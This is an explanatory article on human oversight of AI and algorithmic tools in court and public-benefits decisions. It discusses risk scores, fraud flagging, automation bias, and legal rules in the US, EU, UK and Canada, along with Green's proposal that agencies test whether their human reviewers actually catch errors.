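# Human oversight of AI in court and public benefits decisions

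## How AI enters a court case or a benefits claim, and whom its errors harm

Courts and benefits agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide individual cases. Software estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, flags benefit claims that look fraudulent, reads case files and drafts text for an official to sign. Human oversight means the checks people keep on this software. Under per-case human review, which many writers call "human in the loop", a person must approve or make each individual decision. Under institutional oversight, legislators, auditors, judges or agency heads check whether and how an office uses a system. Which matters more depends partly on where in a case the software is used and what happens to people when it errs.

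### Two cases, from filing to appeal

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many US courts the judge sees a risk score, a number that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. While the case is pending, software can sort the court's queue, transcribe hearings and summarise documents. If the defendant is convicted, another score may estimate the chance of reoffending at sentencing, and a parole board may consult one years later. Appeal judges work from a written record, so the useful tools at that stage are mostly those that handle text. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judging, covers all these uses and notes that a human still makes the final decision. A civil case, such as an eviction or a debt claim, has no bail hearing, but the same text tools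 can be used at almost any step.

When a worker loses a job and claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator at a state agency reviews the claim. According to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* by Martin, Surani and colleagues, the adjudicator mainly has to decide whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they left the job through no fault of their own. Agencies can use AI before the adjudicator opens the file. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to streamline how applicants submit their information, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Other tools can then turn scanned pay slips into text, detect blank answers and send follow-up questions, group similar claims, flag suspected fraud, and propose or make a decision. If the agency denies the claim, the claimant can usually appeal to a hearing officer, then to a review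 board and finally to a court. Each starts from the file that the earlier tools helped build, so an error in reading a document at intake can remain in the file through the last appeal.

### Four kinds of system

A point-based risk score adds up points for facts about a person. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial release, uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. COMPAS, a commercial alternative, seems to have a similarly simple structure, though its maker publishes little about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed crime-risk tool that uses more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Much of the argument about AI in criminal courts is therefore about scores that a clerk could calculate by hand. These scores rank people by risk only moderately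 well. A systematic review found that, for six pretrial tools, the chance of scoring a random person who goes on to fail above a random person who does not ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where random guessing would give 0.5.

Coded eligibility rules are a programme's legal conditions written as software, such as an income limit or a deadline for returning paperwork. They need not learn from data, and many engineers would not call them AI, but they raise the same problem of oversight. KFF Health News reports that state governments rely on companies such as Deloitte to design and run the systems that assess eligibility for food aid and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Arkansas used an algorithm to determine home-care benefits under Medicaid, and thousands of residents lost hours of care. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over the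 algorithm, told Axios that for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

A flagging model marks claims for investigation when they fit a suspicious pattern. The California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) presents fraud detection as a way to spot unusual behaviour before large losses occur. Nevada has bought such a system for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, it gives each potential error a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the most likely mistakes. What happens after a claim is flagged matters a great deal. Nevada's workers look into the case, but in Michigan an unemployment system named MiDAS accused people of fraud on its own.

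Language models, the newest of the four, are programs trained on large amounts of text. They can summarise a file, translate a letter, answer a claimant's question or draft a ruling, but they can also make false statements in fluent prose. Products mix these kinds. For example, Michigan's MiCARA, which checks SNAP cases before approval, combines AI with rules-based indicators.

### How much a tool can change the outcome

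Martin and colleagues rank the possible uses of AI in unemployment insurance by how much they are likely to influence the result. The lowest-ranked uses are software that collects documents into one file and text recognition of the kind the US Postal Service has used since 1965. Tools that translate or summarise documents come next, then tools that check draft decisions for mistakes or group cases for scheduling. Chatbots for claimants rank higher, followed by fraud flags and preliminary decisions that an adjudicator reviews. Fully automatic adjudication, with no human review, ranks highest.

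Given this range, they argue that risk may vary more within benefits work than between benefits work and other fields. If so, a law that labels the whole field "high-risk" and attaches the same duties to every tool will impose duties that don't suit some of them. They criticize a set of White House rules, finished in March 2024, under which federal agencies must determine whether a system is "rights-impacting" and, if it is, take steps such as consulting the public and letting people opt out. If many claimants opted out of a program that merely checks forms for blank answers, the agency would have to run two processes side by side, and everyone would wait longer.

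The blank-form example is persuasive, but the argument rests on illustrations and doesn't measure risk in different fields. The ordering also assumes that each tool does its modest job properly. Upturn (2024), an advocacy group, describes an eligibility system that failed to recognise documents Medicaid enrollees had submitted through an online portal, so people lost coverage for not returning papers they had returned. Receiving documents belongs at the harmless end of the range, but here a failure to register them decided whether people kept their coverage. Officials also find it hard to identify which systems are risky. California's latest inventory lists six high-risk systems, and KQED's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* reports that the state had left some of them out the year before.

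### Who bears the errors

A false positive is a person flagged who should not be, and a false negative is a person missed who should have been flagged. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent, and flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 10 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (correct) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
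| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (correct) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 895 of the 1,000 claims correctly, but seven in ten of the people it flags are honest, because 950 of the claims are honest. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 950 claims correctly and catch no fraud. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of such tools.

Most models produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more of the 50 fraudulent claims but also flags more of the 950 honest ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat that choice as a question of values that data cannot settle, because the two errors harm different people. In fraud detection, a false positive freezes an honest claimant's payments and leaves them to prove their innocence, while a false negative loses public money. At a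 bail hearing, a false positive can jail someone who would have come back to court, while a false negative may release someone who commits a new crime. When a system tests eligibility instead of fraud, a false negative hurts the claimant because it is a wrongful denial, the refusal or stopping of a benefit to which the person is entitled.

MiDAS did far worse than the invented model. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years, and 93 percent of the 22,000 fraud findings the state reviewed involved no fraud, as Blake reports. Some of the accused reported fines as high as $100,000.

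Numbers like these also don't show how errors are spread. If 100 caseworkers decide 10,000 claims and get 5 percent wrong at random, the 500 people who receive a bad decision have little in common. If one program decides the same claims with a single faulty rule that affects 500 people whose eligibility rests on an unusual ground, the overall error rate is still 5 percent, but everyone in that group gets a wrong decision. A claimant who asks a different caseworker to look again has a 19 in 20 chance of a correct answer, while one who goes back through the program gets the same refusal. No single refusal looks odd to the official who signs it, because the program treats all similar cases the same way.

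Dawn Calnen, who runs a disability organisation in Michigan, told KFF Health News that the state's computer system routinely fails to recognise when certain adults with disabilities should receive Medicaid. That is an advocate's account, but Upturn lists a similar fault in Tennessee. Software also spreads an error quickly. A fraud-detection system in California paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year's in 2020. But human mistakes can be systematic too, as when a badly written manual misleads a whole office. And a programmer who finds a faulty rule can correct it for everyone at once.

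### What people get wrong already

A tool's errors are hard to judge without knowing roughly how often agencies err anyway. The best-known American figure is SNAP's payment error rate, which is the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits issued. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate at 10.62 percent for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion.

The figure measures errors as a share of benefit money, not of households, and it adds overpayments to underpayments instead of letting them cancel. If two families are each due $300 and one gets $400 while the other gets $200, the total paid out is correct, but the rate counts $200 of error. In fiscal 2025 reviewers ignored errors of $57 a month or less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Most of the error is overpayment, which came to 10.03 percent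 of benefits in fiscal 2023, compared with 1.64 percent for underpayment. The rate does not measure fraud. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*, which explains how reviewers estimate the rate from samples of cases, describes the errors as largely unintentional. For example, an agency may miscalculate a family's expenses, or a family may forget to report a change in income.

The number has two weaknesses as a human baseline. It reflects people and software working together, since states already run eligibility software, and it covers only households that received benefits. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* covers refusals separately and reports errors in 44.5 percent of denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal 2023. That figure includes late or unclear notices as well as wrong decisions. The decision itself was inaccurate in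 17 percent of cases. The overall error rate was nearly the same in fiscal 2024, at 43.81 percent, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026).

The gap between the two measures matters because only one of them now affects how much states pay. Under a recent federal law, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more must cover 5 to 15 percent of their SNAP benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. The prospect of that expense is driving much of the current interest in AI. Michigan's MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, under $9 a case. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. A state could also lower its payment error rate by turning away doubtful claims, because the rate excludes families who receive nothing. FRAC believes this is already happening and points to Arizona, where the SNAP caseload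 fell by half between January 2025 and February 2026. It is unclear from the drop alone how many of those people were still eligible.

### Matching safeguards to the stakes

American law has long faced the question of how much protection each decision deserves. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his federal disability payments ended. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the cut-off, as the Supreme Court had required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Court disagreed. Its opinion, by Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, names three factors to weigh:

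- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Welfare recipients have barely enough to live on, whereas disability insurance does not depend on financial need. Cases like Eldridge's were also easier to decide on paper because doctors' reports were available. He could still ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals council and finally a court, and he would receive all the benefits he had missed if he won. The Court accepted this arrangement even though people waited more than a year between losing their benefits and getting a decision after a hearing.

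The safeguards can differ from case to case because the factors do. Martin and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that a tool that finds documents for an adjudicator needs less procedure around it than one that refuses claims. The test is less suited to repeated machine error. Powell wrote that procedural rules should follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A faulty decision rule can refuse every member of a small group without affecting most cases, and an agency that looks only at its average error would see no reason for more protection.

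Safeguards also need people to carry them out, and their roles can differ considerably. A caseworker may have to approve each decision. Michigan says MiCARA works this way and that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. The known risk in this role is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A supervisor may instead let the system run, watch it and intervene when something looks wrong. Amanda Renteria, who heads the civic-technology group Code for America, told Axios that agencies should watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Or an auditor may regularly check a random sample of the system's outputs for correctness and fairness, which Martin and colleagues call "human alongside the loop". They say this also helps an agency keep staff who know how to do the work themselves.

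Of the caseworker, supervisor and auditor, only the caseworker can stop a mistake before it reaches the claimant, but the caseworker sees one file at a time. The supervisor sees the totals and will miss a fault too small to noticeably change them. An auditor with a large enough sample can find a pattern of errors, but by then the affected claimants may have gone months without money.

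## The view that a person must decide every case

Many judges and lawmakers accept that AI may inform a decision about someone's liberty or income but insist that a person make it. Supporters of human review in every case argue that a person deciding a claim can do things that a program can't, or can't do with the same authority. This argument doesn't require people to make fewer mistakes than software.

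### What a person adds

Some of the facts that matter never reach the file. Suppose a claimant returned a form nine days late. The software correctly applies the deadline and proposes a denial, but a caseworker who phones the claimant learns that she was in hospital, which the programme accepts as an excuse. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that AI is ill-suited to judging whether someone needs a service or intended to deceive the government, because it takes in limited information and cannot adapt to situations outside its model. They wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, and De Liban is the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm. Their argument was stronger when benefits software only compared database fields. A language model can now read a doctor's letter or ask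 the claimant why the form was late. It will still miss facts that nobody asks about or mentions, and so will a caseworker in a hurry.

The law also leaves some questions open on purpose. In the US, a worker who quits may still receive unemployment benefits if they had "good cause", and legislators use phrases like that because they can't list every good reason in advance. In English law, an official who has discretion acts unlawfully if they apply a fixed policy to every case without being willing to make exceptions. An official who accepts whatever the software proposes comes close to doing that. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that discretion can also let in prejudice, but they consider human judgment necessary because no designer can foresee every circumstance.

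A claimant who loses also needs to know which fact to dispute. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe vague or contradictory denial notices and hours-long phone calls to find out what they mean. Someone who has weighed the evidence can explain what was missing. A language model can also draft fluent reasons, but if the person who signs them has not worked through the file, nobody can confirm that those reasons are why the claim failed.

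Finally, a person can be held responsible. Michigan was left liable for $75 million after lawsuits over its automated fraud accusations, but in the cases where the software had acted alone, no official had judged the claimant dishonest. If an official had been required to make that judgment, a supervisor or an appeal court could have asked them to defend it.

All these advantages depend on what the reviewer does. A caseworker who signs without opening the file has found no new facts and exercised no discretion. The signature identifies someone to blame, but blaming a person who had no real chance to notice the error does little to help the claimant.

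### The position of the English and Welsh judges

The senior judges of England and Wales adopted a strict version of this view on 9 October 2026. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, courts will use AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". The statement is policy, not legislation, and guides the senior judiciary, the court service and the Ministry of Justice as they adopt AI.

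Under this view, some uses of AI are off limits however carefully a judge checks them. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. For other uses, every AI output must be "reviewed, verified and approved by the responsible judicial office holder", who stays fully accountable (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). The guidance described in Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* already made judges personally responsible for material produced in their name.

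Permitted and forbidden uses can be hard to separate. The courts have piloted tools that summarise documents and build chronologies, and a chronology that leaves out a phone call may change how a judge assesses the evidence. To check that nothing important is missing, the judge would have to read the documents the tool was supposed to save them from reading. Rose notes that the pilots also tested how much human checking the tools need. If checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task by hand, the rule will protect litigants but the tools will save little time.

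### When European law treats a decision as automated

The best-known law on the subject is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit clearly has a legal effect, so disputes tend to be about whether the decision was solely automated. European regulators have long advised that an organisation cannot avoid the article by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider the relevant data. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) accordingly defines an automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement, and links an €825 million fine against Uber to such decisions.

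However, Article 22 allows an organisation to automate a decision if a contract with the person affected makes that necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A welfare ministry would normally rely on legislation, so a national parliament can choose to allow automated benefit denials. Police and other criminal justice authorities come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

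In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case, which began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If Article 22 covered only the bank's final step, it would not apply to the agency that had in effect decided the outcome, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

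The ruling concerned loans, but its reasoning applies fairly well to a contractor that scores benefit claimants for a public agency. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a high risk score, the agency can't rely on their signatures alone to show that people made the decisions. Relevant evidence would include how often caseworkers depart from the score and what else they consider.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

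The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its list of "high-risk" systems includes tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A tool that only performs a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people.

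The Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between the company that supplies the system and the agency or court that uses it. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires the supplier to build the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency or court to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supplier could therefore meet its duty by providing a clear display and a working override button, while the agency breaches its own by assigning oversight to an untrained clerk.

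Neither duty applies yet to courts and benefits agencies. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A system already in use before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but suppliers and public authorities must bring all systems intended for public authorities into line by 2 August 2030. The oversight duties may therefore still not cover an older system that wrongly refuses someone's claim in 2029.

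The same amendment softened a duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

The UK inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

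The change generally allows an agency to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, provided that it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules cover sensitive data such as health records, which most disability claims involve. Without the claimant's explicit consent, the agency will normally need both a legal basis for automating the decision and a substantial public interest. For most other claims, UK law now requires human intervention only when the claimant asks for it.

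Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. For now the main guide is a draft from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* summarises the draft as requiring involvement that is active and not tokenistic. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, and the ICO still listed the guidance as forthcoming in its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November.

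Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. A department rates each system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two, it may issue decisions without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where harm is serious and hard to reverse, people must intervene at specific points and a human must make the final decision. Whether a person must decide a benefits case therefore depends largely on how the department rates the loss of a benefit. That loss can seem low-impact if the person can appeal and recover the money, even if they lose their home while they wait.

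In April 2025, the US White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the March 2024 rules that Martin and colleagues criticise. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must train the people who operate these systems, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum applies to federal disability and veterans' benefits but does not directly bind state unemployment offices or the courts.

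State laws fill only part of the gap. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite Colorado, where agencies that use facial recognition must ensure "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects. The broadest American guarantee is constitutional due process, which generally entitles a benefits claimant to notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. The hearing often comes only on appeal, after payments have stopped, as in Eldridge's case.

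### Sixty denials an hour

Suppose an AI system reads benefit claims, proposes denials and drafts the letters. An officer sees a short summary of each case and can open the full file or reject any proposal. She approves one denial a minute, or 420 in a seven-hour day. If 5 percent of the proposals are wrong, 21 of those letters refuse people who qualify. If a proper check took 15 minutes, she could finish only 28 cases a day, and the agency would need 15 officers to keep up.

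| Rule | Does her approval satisfy it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not. The denials would count as solely automated and need a law that authorises them, with safeguards. | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Doubtful. There is no minimum time per case, but she needs training, authority and support. | Applies from December 2027, and as late as August 2030 for older public systems |
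| UK test of meaningful involvement | Probably not. The agency must then provide the four safeguards, and meet stricter conditions if it uses health data. | In force since February 2026 |
| Canadian directive | On its wording, probably yes. At lower impact levels no human is needed, and at higher levels she formally makes the final decision. | In force for federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Uncertain. The agency largely judges for itself what oversight is suitable. | In force for federal agencies |

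Whether a minute is enough to review a denial depends on the evidence behind it. If every denial rests on one missing document, a minute may be enough to confirm that the document isn't in the file, but not to discover that the claimant uploaded it and the portal lost it, as happened to some Medicaid enrollees. If the denials depend on 200 pages of medical records, the officer can't have considered the evidence in that time. A court or regulator would also want to know whether she opens files, how often she rejects a proposal, and what happens to her if she falls behind. A low rejection rate could mean that she isn't checking the proposals or that the system is accurate.

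Under British legislation, a decision by the intelligence services is not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The officer has that opportunity 60 times an hour, so the officer's decisions would easily pass this test. Parliament set a more demanding test for everyone else, which requires a person to actually be involved in the decision rather than just have the opportunity.

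European and British data protection law also give agencies an incentive to describe a hurried reviewer as a real decision-maker. If the officer's involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the special rights to human intervention and to contest the decision no longer apply, though ordinary benefit appeals remain. The claimant can therefore lose protection if nobody checks whether the agency's description is accurate.

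### Judges as overseers

Judges seem to be the reviewers least likely to behave like the officer in the example. Unlike most caseworkers, they are independent, so no manager can order them to accept a score. They have full authority over the result, they are used to testing evidence that someone wants them to believe, and they must often give reasons that a higher court can examine.

The same qualities can make judges' oversight harder to check. A court administrator who tracked how often each judge overrode a system, and pressed the outliers to change, could threaten judicial independence. Legal training also doesn't teach judges how a statistical model fails. In an ordinary hearing the opposing lawyer exposes weak evidence, but there may be nobody to challenge a summary that only the judge has seen.

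In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) considers what follows under the AI Act if courts make judges oversee the AI systems they use. Banks weighs judges' distinctive professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, including selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. Banks concludes that the task is too big for these judges alone and proposes involving judges in another way. This is a serious problem for the view that a person must decide every case, because if judges need help with oversight, caseworkers with less time and authority probably need more.

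In England and Wales, judges also help decide which AI tools the courts may use. Scottish Legal News reports that a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess the legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new product or use goes ahead. A judge in that group can reject a tool for every courtroom, rather than only disregard its output in one case.

### Does naming a reviewer achieve anything?

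Critics, notably Ben Green, who surveyed policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms, object that a law can put a person in the process without making the review effective. The ICO looked at employers who described their recruitment software as only supporting human decisions, and often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The arrangement in benefits work is much the same. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that even the hearing officers who are supposed to correct benefit decisions often defer to the system, or have no other criteria to use because the software has replaced the old ones.

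Defenders can reply that the better rules ask for more than a name. The ICO was able to look past the employers' label because the legal test concerns what people actually do. The AI Act will require competence, training, authority and support. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban are more specific about what agencies should provide:

- enough time for each case, with more staff as the number of AI decisions grows;
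- clear authority, including whether a reviewer can replace the result entirely or only adjust it by a set margin;
- incentives that do not reward speed;
- the claimant's original information, and not just the system's reading of it.

They also suggest that when an agency can't review decisions in time, it should consider presuming that claimants qualify. The agency, instead of the claimant, would then bear the consequences of understaffing. American states would have reason to resist this for food aid, because overpayments raise the payment error rate they are trying to cut.

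The reply rebuts the claim that human review is always a formality. An officer with 15 minutes, the full file and no quota is in a very different position from one with a minute. But an agency could meet all these conditions without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research does not yet show which kind of oversight works best in benefits programmes, or what training reviewers need. They consider review of individual cases necessary but too narrow. They argue that if a system regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, staff with authority over it should correct the system itself rather than leave caseworkers to adjust each client's hours.

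## The view that the institution must answer for errors, not the individual reviewer

Some critics think the law should require agencies to test whether their reviewers catch errors before putting a system into use. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest case for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that laws requiring a person in each decision give reviewers a job that people mostly do badly. Agencies can then adopt poor systems on the assumption that a reviewer will correct their errors, and blame the reviewer for errors that get through. Green wants agency leaders to answer for the choice of system.

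### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. He found three approaches to human oversight.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Many also let people request a human review afterwards. Another 14 emphasise discretion, meaning that an official must be free to depart from the software's recommendations. This group includes Canada's directive and all ten risk-score documents. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its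 output.

He thinks restrictions on solely automated decisions achieve the least. In courts and child protection, a person usually makes the final decision, so the restrictions rarely apply. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it.

His objection to the other two approaches depends on how people behave when software advises them. In the experiments he cites, people often followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Explanations of the software's reasoning sometimes made them trust wrong answers more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Outside the lab, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made a different mistake by often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and many more people stayed in jail.

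Green attributes these failures partly to the task itself. An agency typically buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This argument is strong for predictions but weaker for facts. A caseworker may be worse than a risk score at predicting who will miss a court date but still be able to see that a pay slip belongs to someone else.

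### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory studies and risk scores, and all of it predates 2022. Many of the experiments asked members of the public, not officials, to make predictions. None of the reviewer studies Green relies on measures how well benefits caseworkers check claims. He uses welfare systems such as MiDAS as examples of bad software. He also does not consider language models that summarise a file or draft reasons, which may mislead a reviewer in different ways from a numerical score.

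The court records are closer to real decisions but harder to interpret. A judge who detains someone whose score favored release has made a mistake only if the score was right about that person. The racial pattern is harder to explain away, because judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Some field evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. In a later field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), child protection workers who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, gender and income than the algorithm alone would have. For benefits, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of review involving Avola, a Dutch tool that applies eligibility rules.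 Caseworkers have the final say, but they may trust the tool because it simply "implements the law" and so miss that its data are out of date.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad. Green allows that better design might help, and says how much it could help is an open question. His case for testing doesn't depend on the broader claim, because if review works in some offices and fails in others, a law should not assume that it works in any particular one.

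### Who takes the blame

The second half of the critique concerns the effects of assuming that review works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court had to decide whether it was good enough to do so. The court avoided that decision by pointing to the judge's discretion.

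The same assumption can protect an agency's leaders. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had investigated poorly, but the chief and the suppliers had given them the system.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known name to the pattern in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. That person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had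 no direct gauge for a critical water level, the substitute reading misled the operators, and managers had put off repairs to a part that had been failing for weeks.

A caseworker who sees only a program's summary of a claim is in a similar position, because the screen may not show the information needed to spot the mistake. But Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly after sudden and widely reported accidents, and does not think every automated system creates a crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced them to the software, and the operators largely escaped blame. Wrongful benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly. The public may well blame the agency for them, as it did in Michigan, while caseworkers risk discipline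 or a bad appraisal in private.

Green would not excuse staff completely. He would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the system and whether it was reasonable to expect them to catch the error. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar position on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They studied a biology laboratory and recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people equipped to intervene.

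### Justification, then public approval

Green proposes two stages that an agency must complete before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, it writes a report that justifies the algorithm and any human review of it. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and he would ban police facial recognition on this ground. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

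| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with software only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people and software will work together, the agency must also show that people can do the checking it expects of them and that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the tool. The agency must also plan how to monitor reviewers once the system is running.

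In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. For cities, his model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded to them.

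### A tool that recommends suspensions

Suppose a benefits agency wants a tool that compares claimants' declared income with payroll records and recommends suspending payments when the two don't match. A caseworker would approve each suspension.

The agency would first have to show that it is allowed to suspend payments in this way. For American welfare recipients, *Goldberg v. Kelly* forbids cutting off payments before a hearing, so a tool designed to do that would fail at this first step. The agency would then have to separate the rule-based parts of the decision from the rest. Checking whether someone earned more than the limit is mostly arithmetic, but deciding whether they had a good reason for not reporting the income requires discretion. A tool that recommended suspension without leaving that question to a person should be refused.

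The agency would then need error rates from past cases, overall and for different groups of claimants, and evidence that the payroll records are accurate. It would also have to disclose the code and the data used to develop the tool. If the supplier refused to allow this, the agency would have another reason to reject the tool.

To test the human review, the agency could use 400 closed files whose correct outcome it knows, including 300 in which payments should continue. Suppose caseworkers without the tool wrongly suspend payments in 20 of those 300 cases, while the tool recommends suspending them in 40. Caseworkers who see its recommendations reject 12 of those 40 and approve the other 28. The agency could truthfully say that its reviewers catch 30 percent of the tool's wrongful suspensions, but eight more people would wrongly lose their payments than without the tool, so the agency could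 not adopt it under Green's standard.

The agency might try again, this time having caseworkers record their own decision before they see the recommendation, a technique he considers promising. If wrongful suspensions fell to 14, the tool would do better than the present process on that measure. The agency would also have to show that caseworkers were not approving everyone, including the 100 people who should have been suspended.

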